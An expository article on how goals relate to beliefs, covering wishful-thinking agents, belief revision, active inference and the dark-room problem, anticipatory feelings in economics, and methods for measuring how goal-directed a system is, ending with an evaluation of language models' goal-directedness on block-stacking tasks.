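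*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) defines a wishful thinker more directly, as an agent that systematically believes what it strongly desires unless it has a reason to believe otherwise. Its standard model avoids wishful thinking by ranking states separately by plausibility and by desirability. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) cites experiments by Engelmann and colleagues which suggest that people think wishfully to reduce their anxiety about bad events.

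### Keeping goals out of beliefs

The diner could also drive to the restaurant without believing that it is open. If the belief set includes both possibilities and they are equally likely, maximising expected utility already favours driving. Boella and colleagues have the agent choose a single belief set because this makes planning quicker, but it may also lead to worse plans, because a diner who is sure that the restaurant is open has no reason to phone first. Their 2007 paper does not settle whether an agent should sometimes adopt neither belief.

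In other theories, goals have no influence on beliefs. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive goals from preference orderings over outcomes and give beliefs priority wherever the two conflict. In their example, Alice would most like to visit John on Saturday, then to visit her parents, then to watch a film at home. If she learns that John is away, she intends to visit her parents. Visiting John remains her goal, because they use "goal" for the outcome she prefers, whether or not she thinks she can achieve it. Only intentions have to pass what they call the "wishful thinking filter", which removes outcomes that conflict with her beliefs.

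In this theory, beliefs can still create desires, but desires don't influence beliefs. If Alice wants to visit John and believes that she takes him chocolates whenever she visits, she also wants to take him chocolates. In *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs*, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2008) likewise let desires depend on knowledge but never the reverse, although both had also worked on the 2007 proposal.

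Governatori and colleagues' theory can handle the restaurant example without requiring Alice to choose a belief. Suppose she has one reason to think it is a holiday and another to think it isn't, and neither is stronger. Neither conclusion then follows in their logic. Since she doesn't believe the restaurant is closed, eating there passes the filter and can become her intention. She drives to the restaurant, as Boella and colleagues recommend, but without having persuaded herself that it is open.

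### Ranking belief sets directly

Before any of this work, Doyle (1991) suggested in *Rational Belief Revision* that agents should rank belief sets directly and adopt one they prefer at least as much as any other. Under AGM, an agent should give up as few beliefs as possible. Doyle argues that the reason is economic rather than logical, since beliefs are useful for acting and take effort to acquire. If so, an agent should also consider the disadvantages of holding a belief. Doyle gives the example of Winston Smith in *1984*, who would be better off not knowing certain facts because he faces torture if he reveals that he knows them.

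Doyle also objects to AGM's treatment of ties. If the diner likes two belief sets equally, under AGM the diner keeps only the beliefs common to both, and the result may be worse than either set. Doyle would let the diner choose one of them. But a diner who preferred to remain undecided, perhaps to phone first, could rank the set of shared beliefs highest.

An agent that revises its beliefs this way may violate several of AGM's requirements. For example, when it has to ensure that it doesn't hold some belief, and it already doesn't, it may drop an unrelated belief that it would rather not have. Doyle shows that the requirements do hold if the agent always prefers believing more to believing less. AGM therefore builds in a preference that many agents may not have.

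It is also unclear where the agent's ranking should come from. In practice, an agent might prefer beliefs that are more specific, more recent or from a better source, and these criteria can conflict. Doyle cites a theorem, proved with Michael Wellman, that resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. When there are more than two alternatives, no method of combining such criteria can meet all of the following conditions:

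- It produces a consistent overall ranking whatever the individual criteria happen to favour.
- If at least one criterion favours an alternative and none opposes it, the overall ranking favours it too.
- The ranking of two alternatives depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides the ranking.
- If any criterion can compare two alternatives, the overall ranking compares them as well.

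One way round the theorem is to give one criterion priority and use the others only to break ties. The 2009 paper does something similar by using goals only when the agent has no more reason to believe one alternative than the other. This prevents goals from overriding evidence, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend heavily on very small differences in evidence. If the diner thought there was a 51% chance that the restaurant was closed, the diner would stay at home, even though driving would be worth 49 on average and staying only 10.

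### Whether the ranking defines having a goal

Boella and colleagues describe their work as a way to derive the kind of ranking that Doyle proposed. They start with the agent's desires and payoffs, use these to rank goal sets, and then use that ranking to rank belief sets. An agent with no desires would have only the empty goal set under every belief set, so it would rank all its belief sets equally. The theory therefore presupposes goals and can't explain what it is to have a goal.

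An agent that ranks its belief sets does not necessarily have a goal, because an AGM agent can revise its beliefs using a ranking of plausibility alone. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) describes a proof that a pattern of revision is compatible with all eight AGM requirements exactly when such a ranking could have produced it. Economists use the same kind of condition to decide whether someone's choices fit a preference ordering.

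The philosopher Hans Rott concluded from these parallels that practical reasoning is more basic than reasoning about what is true. Olsson (2003), in *Belief Revision, Rational Choice and the Unity of Reason*, accepts the mathematics but argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. The parallels don't help to define goals either, because a ranking of belief sets may reflect only what the agent finds plausible. Conversely, an agent such as Alice can have goals without using them to choose her beliefs.

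If some agents choose beliefs according to their goals, their behaviour is harder to interpret. An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance might see the diner driving to the restaurant and conclude that the diner had good evidence that it was open. But the diner may have had equally good evidence that it was closed, and chosen to believe it was open because they were hungry.

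## Goals that consist in having certain beliefs or expectations

The hungry diner chose to believe that the restaurant was open as a means to eating there. Two other theories make beliefs or expectations part of the goal itself. In active inference, an agent's goal is a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, so the goal has the same mathematical form as a prediction. In some economic models, people care about what they believe as well as what happens, like a patient who would rather not know a test result. An obvious objection to both theories is that an agent could satisfy such a goal by changing its beliefs and leaving the world as it is.

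### Goals as probability distributions

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares active inference with the more familiar theory of expected utility maximisation. In place of a utility function, the active inference agent has a goal distribution *g*, which gives high probability to the observations the agent wants and low probability to the others. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it is 0 for an observation with probability 1 and grows as the probability falls. The agent measures this surprise against *g* rather than against what it predicts. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is surprising relative to *g* even when the creature fully expects to be cold, so it puts on a coat.

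Suppose *g* gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. With natural logarithms, the surprise of warmth is 0.11 nats and the surprise of cold is 2.30 nats. If the creature is warm with probability 0.95 in the coat and 0.4 without it, the expected surprise is 0.22 nats with the coat (0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30) and 1.42 nats without it.

Expected surprise is the first of two terms in the score that an active inference agent tries to make as low as possible. Levine writes this score, the expected free energy of a policy π, as

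F(π) = Σₜ E[−log *g*(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at time *t*, and zₜ is the state of the world at that time, which the agent can't see directly. The agent computes both terms from what its world model predicts will happen if it follows the policy. The second term is the information it expects each observation to give about the hidden state.

Without the second term, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility, where the utility of a future is *u* = Σₜ log *g*(xₜ). Conversely, any bounded utility function on observations equals log *g* plus a constant for some distribution *g*. For example, a mouse with utility 1 for finding cheese and 0 for finding none has a goal distribution of 0.73 for cheese and 0.27 for no cheese. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) makes the broader claim that any scheme for optimising some objective can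 count as minimising surprise if the agent's preferences are set to match. Saying that an agent minimises surprise therefore rules out very little unless we also specify the distribution.

The translation covers only utilities that depend on observations and add up over time. Someone who wants their grandchildren to be happy after their own death wants something they will never observe, and no distribution over their own observations represents that goal.

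### The value of information

An agent that maximises expected utility seeks information only if it expects the information to help it get something else. The active inference agent values information directly, looking one step ahead. Levine describes this as a substitute for full planning that takes less computation. For example, if a mouse thinks the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and it can find out with one sniff, the sniff is worth 0.69 nats to the mouse even if it gets no cheese.

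The size of the utilities now matters. Multiplying every utility by 100 doesn't change what an expected-utility maximiser chooses. But for an active inference mouse, a sniff worth 0.69 matters a lot next to cheese worth 1 and very little next to cheese worth 100. The goal distribution therefore determines both what the agent wants and how much it will give up to learn something.

The second term can also have an odd effect. Suppose the creature can always feel whether it is warm, nothing else about the world is hidden from it, and it can choose a heated suit that never fails. The information it expects to gain is then its uncertainty about whether it will be warm.

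| Option | Chance of warmth | Expected surprise | Expected information | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| No coat | 0.40 | 1.42 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Heated suit | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The creature prefers the coat that sometimes leaves it cold to the suit that never does. When the creature can observe everything, the score measures how far its predictions are from *g*, and the best possible policy would keep it warm exactly 90% of the time. A designer who wants the creature to be warm as often as possible has to set *g*(warm) very close to 1.

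### The dark-room problem

If the agent measured surprise against its own predictions instead of a separate goal distribution, it would do best to go wherever its observations were most predictable. Critics of active inference point out that a dark, quiet room would be ideal for such an agent, and that animals don't behave this way. The creature in the example would have an expected surprise of 0.20 in the coat, 0.67 without it, and 0 lying down in the snow, where it is certain to be cold.

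Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed the problem in a 2012 paper written as a conversation. In it Friston, who developed the theory, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world as well as on its sensations. Evolution and experience have given most animals a model that predicts food, movement and company, so they find a dark room surprising and leave it. Animals adapted to living in caves have a different model and stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same reply and concludes that the dark room problem is a "misapprehension" about what surprise means.

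Chris Thornton objects in the conversation that this makes the theory true by definition. If the agent can have any model at all, any behaviour will be unsurprising under some model. If it has no model beyond the frequencies of its sensations, the theory is no longer true by definition, but it predicts that animals will head for the nearest dark room. Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to natural selection, where an animal exists because it is fit and is fit because it exists. The circularity may be acceptable in a general principle about living things, but it is less helpful in a definition of having a goal, because the theory replaces the desire for food with an expectation of food and doesn't specify which expectations an animal has.

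Later versions of the theory specify these expectations separately, as the goal distribution. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* argues that this solves the problem, because people don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. In the example, using the goal distribution gives lying in the snow an expected surprise of 2.30, the worst of all the options.

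Levine names the information term as the other standard answer, but it doesn't work alone. In a dark room, an agent that measures surprise against its own predictions expects to see black and learn nothing, so its score is 0. No other place can score lower, because the information an observation carries can't exceed the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe. The information term makes the agent leave the room if the agent has a separate goal distribution that favours no observation over another, because then its options differ only in how much information they offer.

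The problem can still arise in practice. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a learning agent that, while exploring, prefers whatever its world model already treats as certain. Minimising expected free energy would then keep the agent where it expects to learn least. The remedy is to adjust a scaling parameter so that the agent chooses actions that should improve its model.

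### How the goal distribution affects behaviour

Researchers usually write the goal distribution by hand, and Torresan and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. Their simulated agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could see where they were but had to learn what their moves did. "Hard" goals put nearly all the probability on one square, while "soft" goals spread it according to distance from the target. Some agents also had a separate goal for each step along a route, which the paper calls goal shaping. Each of the four combinations was tested with ten agents, and each agent had 200 attempts.

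The agents with hard goals for every step did best, and all ten succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Those with soft goals for every step learned more slowly and still failed occasionally. The success rate of agents without intermediate goals fell sharply at around the fiftieth attempt and then recovered, after which at least 60% of them succeeded on most attempts. But these agents learned more about the grid. They eventually found all six shortest routes, while the agents with intermediate goals kept to one, so Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without intermediate goals might cope better if something blocked a route.

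The agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated plans that missed the target above plans that reached it, because part of their score, the risk, measures how far the predicted position is from the goal distribution at every step. Suppose *g* gives the target square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A step adds 4.6 to the risk if the agent is sure it will be on a wrong square, but only 1.9 if it has no idea where it will be, mainly because the measure subtracts the agent's uncertainty about its position from the expected surprise. A familiar four-move route that passes through three wrong squares before reaching the target has a total risk of about 13.9. An untried plan of the same length that could lead anywhere has a total of about 7.6, so it looks better even if it goes nowhere near the target.

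The agents mostly reached the target anyway. They chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it, rather than by following the single most probable plan. Someone who watched them succeed could easily have assumed that they ranked the successful plans highest.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that writing a goal distribution amounts to designing a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's results in reinforcement learning. They also argue that minimising free energy doesn't make an agent goal-directed unless somebody specifies what it prefers. Active inference is a way of representing goals and acting on them, but it doesn't explain where they come from.

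### Is the goal a belief?

Some proponents of active inference hold that desires are a kind of prediction. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and pressing makes the expectation come true. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a belief should change when it doesn't fit the world, whereas a desire that doesn't fit gives the agent a reason to change the world. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent both that their hand is by their side and that they want it on the mug, and a single state can't represent both. Proponents usually answer that the brain gives the prediction so much weight that contrary evidence can't alter it. But then the prediction lacks the sensitivity to evidence that a belief should have, and this answer is hard to square with people's ability to monitor and correct a movement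 while they make it.

The weighting also makes it hard to learn that something is no longer worth wanting. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum report an example from Colin Klein. Suppose a person drinks because they firmly predict that they drink water when thirsty. If the water turns out to be contaminated, they need to revise the prediction. But if evidence could easily change it, a long spell of thirst without water would also weaken it, and they would stop looking for water when they needed it most. The prediction could include exceptions, but it would need a vast number of them. A person whose desires are separate from their predictions can just stop wanting that water.

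Junker and colleagues argue that versions of the theory based on expected free energy avoid these problems because they contain desires separate from beliefs. A typical program stores what the agent believes about its surroundings in two tables, and the outcomes it prefers in a third. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue and still prefers red. This preference works like a desire, even if it is a probability distribution, because the agent uses it to choose between policies and doesn't revise it to match what it sees.

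In 1988, the philosopher David Lewis argued against a related proposal, that wanting something is just believing it would be good. Suppose someone's desire to wear a coat equals the probability they give to "wearing it would be good", say 1/2, and they independently think it 50% likely that they will wear it. Lewis evaluates an option on the supposition that it happens, so learning that they will wear the coat shouldn't change how much they want to. If the desire is the belief, learning this shouldn't change the probability that wearing the coat would be good either, whatever they have learned before. Now suppose they first learn that they will wear the coat, or that wearing it would be good, or both. The probability that wearing it would be good rises to 2/3. If they then learn that they will wear it, the probability falls back to 1/2, although it should have stayed at 2/3. Lewis's argument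 concerns beliefs about what is good, so it doesn't directly refute the view that desires are expectations. But Junker and colleagues also quote his more general remark that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief), which applies to both views.

Other researchers still hope to do without the distinction. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from the idea that the brain prioritizes certain predictions. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, defines desire as a chain of inferences from the agent's feelings to its confidence in particular policies. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, accept that the mathematics has no term for desire, but argue that this need not conflict with explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires.

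### Goals as models

In *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) wants to treat beliefs and goals as similar without defining either by predictions alone. He proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The agent can then work out how far the world is from its goal and in which direction to move, which it can't learn from a utility function.

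Ngo is dissatisfied with the usual predictive account, in which a world model is whatever generates predictions of observations. He compares this to defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which is technically correct but leaves out the disagreement and bargaining that produce them. Ngo suspects that a world model likewise consists of many partial models that sometimes conflict, and that the important question is how they produce a single prediction.

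*On Goal-Models* describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function can score any possible world, but usually by simple features, such as how much people consume. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how much worse one flawed cathedral is than another, or which gambles between them to accept. The architect has a goal but only a partial preference ordering. Ngo calls the idea "inchoate" and admits to not knowing exactly what a world model is, so this isn't yet a testable definition.

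### Caring about what one believes

Economists came to a similar subject by studying feelings such as anxiety and hope. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility to include what people feel while they wait to find out what will happen. These feelings can make their preferences inconsistent over time. For example, an investor may choose safe assets to avoid months of worry, then wish to gamble on the last day, when the worry is over.

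The theory needs more than a dislike of bad news to explain why a patient might avoid a medical test, because the patient already feels bad about the possibility of having the disease. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that they have it, and being certain of having it would cause 10 units of anxiety. If anxiety is proportional to the probability, they feel 2 units without the test. With the test, they have a 20% chance of 10 units and an 80% chance of none, which is also 2 on average.

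The patient avoids the test if small risks bother them less than proportionately. If their anxiety is 10 times the square of the probability, then at a 20% risk of illness they feel 0.4 units without the test and 2 on average with it. For someone alarmed by even a small risk, the test is a relief. The patient may also have practical reasons to take it. If early treatment would be worth 5 units to them when they are ill, the test gains them 1 unit on average, which is less than the extra 1.6 units of anxiety. If treatment would be worth 15, they gain 3 and should take the test. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, analyse this trade-off between emotional harm and better decisions, including how accurate a person would want the information to be. *Anticipatory Utility* describes a related model of AIDS policy that accounts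 for people's fear of testing, and explores how to encourage them to be tested.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, find that theories of this kind explain less than one might expect. In their model, as described in an earlier version of the paper, a person chooses among sources of information to maximise the expected utility of their later beliefs, knowing that they will update by Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the average probability they expect to hold after consulting a source equals the probability they hold now. Any part of their utility that is proportional to the probability therefore has the same expected value whichever source they choose, so it can't affect the choice.

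Imagine a second patient who enjoys believing that they are ill, and whose satisfaction is 20 times the probability they assign to being ill, minus 10 times its square. At a 20% risk, this patient gets 3.6 units of satisfaction without the test and an average of 2 with it, so the test leaves them 1.6 units worse off, the same amount that the first patient lost through anxiety. If the test has no practical use, the two patients will make the same choice at every level of risk and for every possible test. An observer who saw only which tests they took could not tell which of them hoped to be healthy.

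People seem to want information for its own sake or for how it makes them feel. Eliaz and Schotter, in *Paying for Confidence*, found that people about to make a risky decision would pay to learn how likely it was to be right, even when the answer couldn't change what they did. They attribute this to a desire to feel more confident. But someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect information to make them more confident on average. The explanation therefore works only if a rise in confidence pleases people more than an equal fall upsets them, or if they don't expect to update correctly.

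### Satisfying the goal by changing the belief

Suppose the first patient could take a harmless pill that would convince them they were healthy. Their anxiety would fall from 0.4 to 0. If treatment is worth 5 to them, they should take the pill, because they were going to avoid the test anyway and the pill won't change whether they get treated. If treatment is worth 15, they should refuse, because a patient who feels certain of being healthy won't get tested or treated. Caring about outcomes as well as beliefs therefore protects people from self-deception only when their beliefs affect what they do and the outcome matters enough to them.

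Eliaz and Spiegler's model has no such pill, because the patient can choose what to find out but not what to conclude from it. Models of wishful thinking drop this restriction. Leahy (2017) notes that these models need a reason for people to care about more than the accuracy of their beliefs, and a constraint on how they choose those beliefs. Leahy also cites experiments by Balcetis and Dunning in which the prospect of a monetary reward influenced how people perceived ambiguous information. If people can adjust their beliefs even slightly, the constraint is a matter of degree. It comes from how belief works rather than from the preference, which a comforting false belief satisfies as well as good health does.

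Active inference does better if it keeps goals and beliefs apart. The cold creature can't improve its score by persuading itself that it is warm, because its goal concerns what it will observe, and it will still feel the cold. But it could meet its goal without being warm, for example if a lamp warmed the nerves in its skin while its body stayed cold. The score also depends on the creature's own world model. If it came to believe that it was as likely to be warm without the coat as with it, its expected surprise for going without the coat would fall from 1.42 to 0.22, while its real chance of being warm stayed at 0.4. In Levine's account the world model is fixed, which prevents this. An agent that learns needs some other safeguard, such as a rule that only evidence, not the goal, may change the model.

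Without that separation, the objection is much stronger. Suppose the creature's goal is simply a belief, fixed at 0.9, that it will be warm. For its other beliefs to be consistent with this, it must expect to wear the coat with a probability of about 0.91. If that expectation leads it to put the coat on, the goal has worked as intended. But if the belief is fixed at 0.97, even being certain it will wear the coat isn't enough. The creature can then restore consistency only by overestimating the warmth of the coat or the weather. An ambitious goal would therefore distort the creature's beliefs about the world, which might make it act badly in pursuit of other goals too.

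An agent can also become satisfied by changing what it wants. Junker and colleagues describe simulations by Noor Sajid and others in which agents learned from experience to prefer whatever they observed most often. Where obstacles were more common than the goal, the agents learned to seek out obstacles. Ngo thinks people do something similar to protect their identities. Someone who thinks of themselves as successful may choose goals that fit this self-image and avoid evidence against it.

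Whether a mouse would take the pill could show which kind of goal it has. A mouse that wants cheese, and understands that the pill would only make it believe it had eaten some, has no reason to take it, because it predicts that there will be no cheese. A mouse that wants to believe it has eaten cheese should take the pill. An animal that explores to find out where the cheese is represents an intermediate case, because its goal concerns its own beliefs but it wants them to be true. False certainty wouldn't help this animal. The animal would also gain nothing from it under Levine's formula, because an agent that is already certain expects no information from looking.

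## Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

The pill is imaginary, and an observer usually has only a record of what the mouse did. Several researchers have tried to use such records to judge whether a system pursues a goal, or to measure how much it does. Levine holds that agency comes in degrees, and thinks people's reluctance to ascribe goals to machines deserves an answer. Levine also thinks a mathematical answer needs definitions precise enough to measure a system's goals and beliefs.

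### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description gives the system's output for each input. An agent description gives a utility function and supposes that the system mostly does what maximises it. The observer gives the two kinds equal probability at the start, works out how probable each makes the observed actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

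P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

Suppose a mouse makes 20 turns, ten with the smell of cheese on the left and ten with it on the right, and always goes towards the smell. The agent description has one unknown, how often the mouse picks the better direction. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 20 correct turns have a probability of 1/21. The device description has two unknowns, because it treats the two positions of the smell separately. The ten identical turns for each position have a probability of 1/11, so all 20 turns have a probability of 1/121. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the mouse is an agent is 121/142, or about 85%. The agent description does better because a single fact about the mouse covers both positions.

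Orseau and colleagues did the same calculation for a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, while in the device descriptions it reacts to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. The table gives the total surprise of the triangle's moves, in nats, under each kind of description.

| Behaviour | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
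|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so going straight to a balloon favours "agent" by more than 900 to 1. The verdicts mostly agree with intuition, but they depend on which descriptions the observer has thought of. The figure of 30.3 assumes that agents sometimes change their minds. Without that assumption it rises to 92.1, and the method classifies the triangle as a device. For the random moves, the method gives a 92% probability of a device. But a description that made all four moves equally likely would have a surprise of 138.6, which is lower than under either the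 agent or the device description.

In principle, the observer could consider every possible program and give shorter ones a higher prior probability. But a device can be a program that contains a planner and a goal, so any agent also has a device description, which is longer only by the length of the planner. The evidence for "agent" can therefore never exceed a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This weakens the equivalence between the two descriptions, but it may make everything look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for the time spent planning.

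The method doesn't test whether a system deliberates. One of Orseau and colleagues' examples is the neural network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Without AlphaGo's search through future moves, the network only reacts to the position, but it still plays well, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because its goal and its mechanism can both be described briefly.

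### Predicting with a noisy optimiser

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing if it helps to predict behaviour, and they measure how much it helps. The observer picks a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success an agent could have, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it. When the agent makes only one choice, this policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). β is 0 for an agent that acts at random and grows as the agent favours better actions more reliably. The observer uses the β that best predicts the behaviour and compares the resulting predictions with random guessing.

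Take a mouse that can turn left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β is ln 2, because exp(ln 2) is 2, exp(−ln 2) is 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) is 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual turn, minus the same figure for a guess:

- Noisy optimiser: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Random guess: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats

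A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The 80% mouse scores 0.19, little more than a quarter of the maximum, even though it is usually right. The score is easier to understand as the amount of evidence that each turn provides. A mouse that heads for the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because it avoids the cheese just as predictably. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

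Fitting β makes the units of utility irrelevant. If the observer fixed β at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese would look more goal-directed when the cheese was worth 2 than when it was worth 1. The maximum score still depends on the size of the problem. It doubles if the mouse makes two such turns, so comparing raw scores from a small grid and a large one would be misleading.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The optimal policy scored 37.8 with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. A larger target is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

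They also had a program search for the utility function that best predicted each policy. The resulting scores stayed between 32 and 36 however large the target was. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well. With four goal squares, the best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one the researchers had set.

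The gap was much wider for agents that made mistakes. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the goal it was pursuing and 26.1 for the best-fitting one. This is probably because the measure is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rare, whereas these agents were as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else. An agent whose mistakes don't fit that assumption can therefore appear much less directed towards its goal than it is.

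The measure also can't distinguish means from ends. Suppose the mouse's moves affect its dinner only through where the mouse and the cheese end up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse then scores at least as high for aiming at some final arrangement of mouse and cheese as it does for aiming at dinner. They consider this an advantage because an observer can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. But it doesn't help an observer who wants to know the mouse's ultimate goal.

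The score also depends on which variables the observer considers. If these include the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score may be far too low.

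### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method is based only on what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent. In their own test, the experimenter changes one rule at a time, for example by reversing the odds on the cheese for the mouse on ice, and checks whether the policy adapts.

Their rewired thermostat fails this test. Suppose it turns a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and an electrician connects an air conditioner to the same switch. On a cold day, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and leaves it running as the room gets colder.

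The thermostat passes only if the system includes its designers, who would have reversed the settings had they known about the air conditioner. To check why they would adapt, the experimenter can tell them that the switch won't be connected to anything. If they then stop caring which machine is in the room, they were adapting because of what the switch does. The experimenter can also make the temperature irrelevant to the comfort of the people in the room. If the designers still adapt, they value the temperature for itself, and if they don't, they valued it only as a means to comfort. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't distinguish these two cases.

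Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are like the thermostat. Their policy is fixed once training ends and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, though retraining would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. A commenter on their online summary found this counterintuitive, because most people think of an agent as a physical thing, not as a thing together with its history.

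A system's failure to adapt is evidence against goal-directedness only if the change should have affected what it does. When the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 90% to 60%, right is still the better direction for the mouse on ice, with a 55% chance of success. A mouse that keeps going right gives no evidence either way. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which few animals do. Adapting isn't evidence of deliberation, since a mouse can also adapt by slowly relearning its habits through trial and error.

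MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, have since criticised its procedure for requiring the modeller to label some variables as rules and others as ordinary facts, when nothing determines which are which. If the modeller describes the mouse without any variables for rules, the procedure finds no agent. It also gives only a yes-or-no result. But MacDermott and colleagues concede that their own score may not hold up when circumstances change, and suggest that experiments like Kenton and colleagues' might separate true goals from goals that merely fit the data so far. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests based on interventions, to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one.

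### Willingness and ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may want it very much and have a poor sense of smell, or have an excellent sense of smell and not be very hungry. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that measures based on performance confuse the two. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has:

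goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

If tests show that the mouse can tell where the cheese is 90% of the time, its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 0.75. If it can tell only 80% of the time, it scores 1, because it is doing as well as it can.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring of 2025. Newer models have since replaced them all, so the results are more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current systems. The models worked with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%.

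To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to find the height of one block. They recorded its errors and then simulated 10,000 builders that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was the best result the model's abilities allowed. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it only had to name the division, but sometimes it also had to build the towers while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted it.

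Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the difference was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and continued without doing so. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm. With errors of about 1 cm, that difference was too small to be good evidence that the second block was taller.

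The score differs from performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high for goal-directedness on it, because they built about as well as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building alone but no better than the others at the full task, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

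To test whether the models simply do worse in long conversations, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell far short of the best its abilities allowed.

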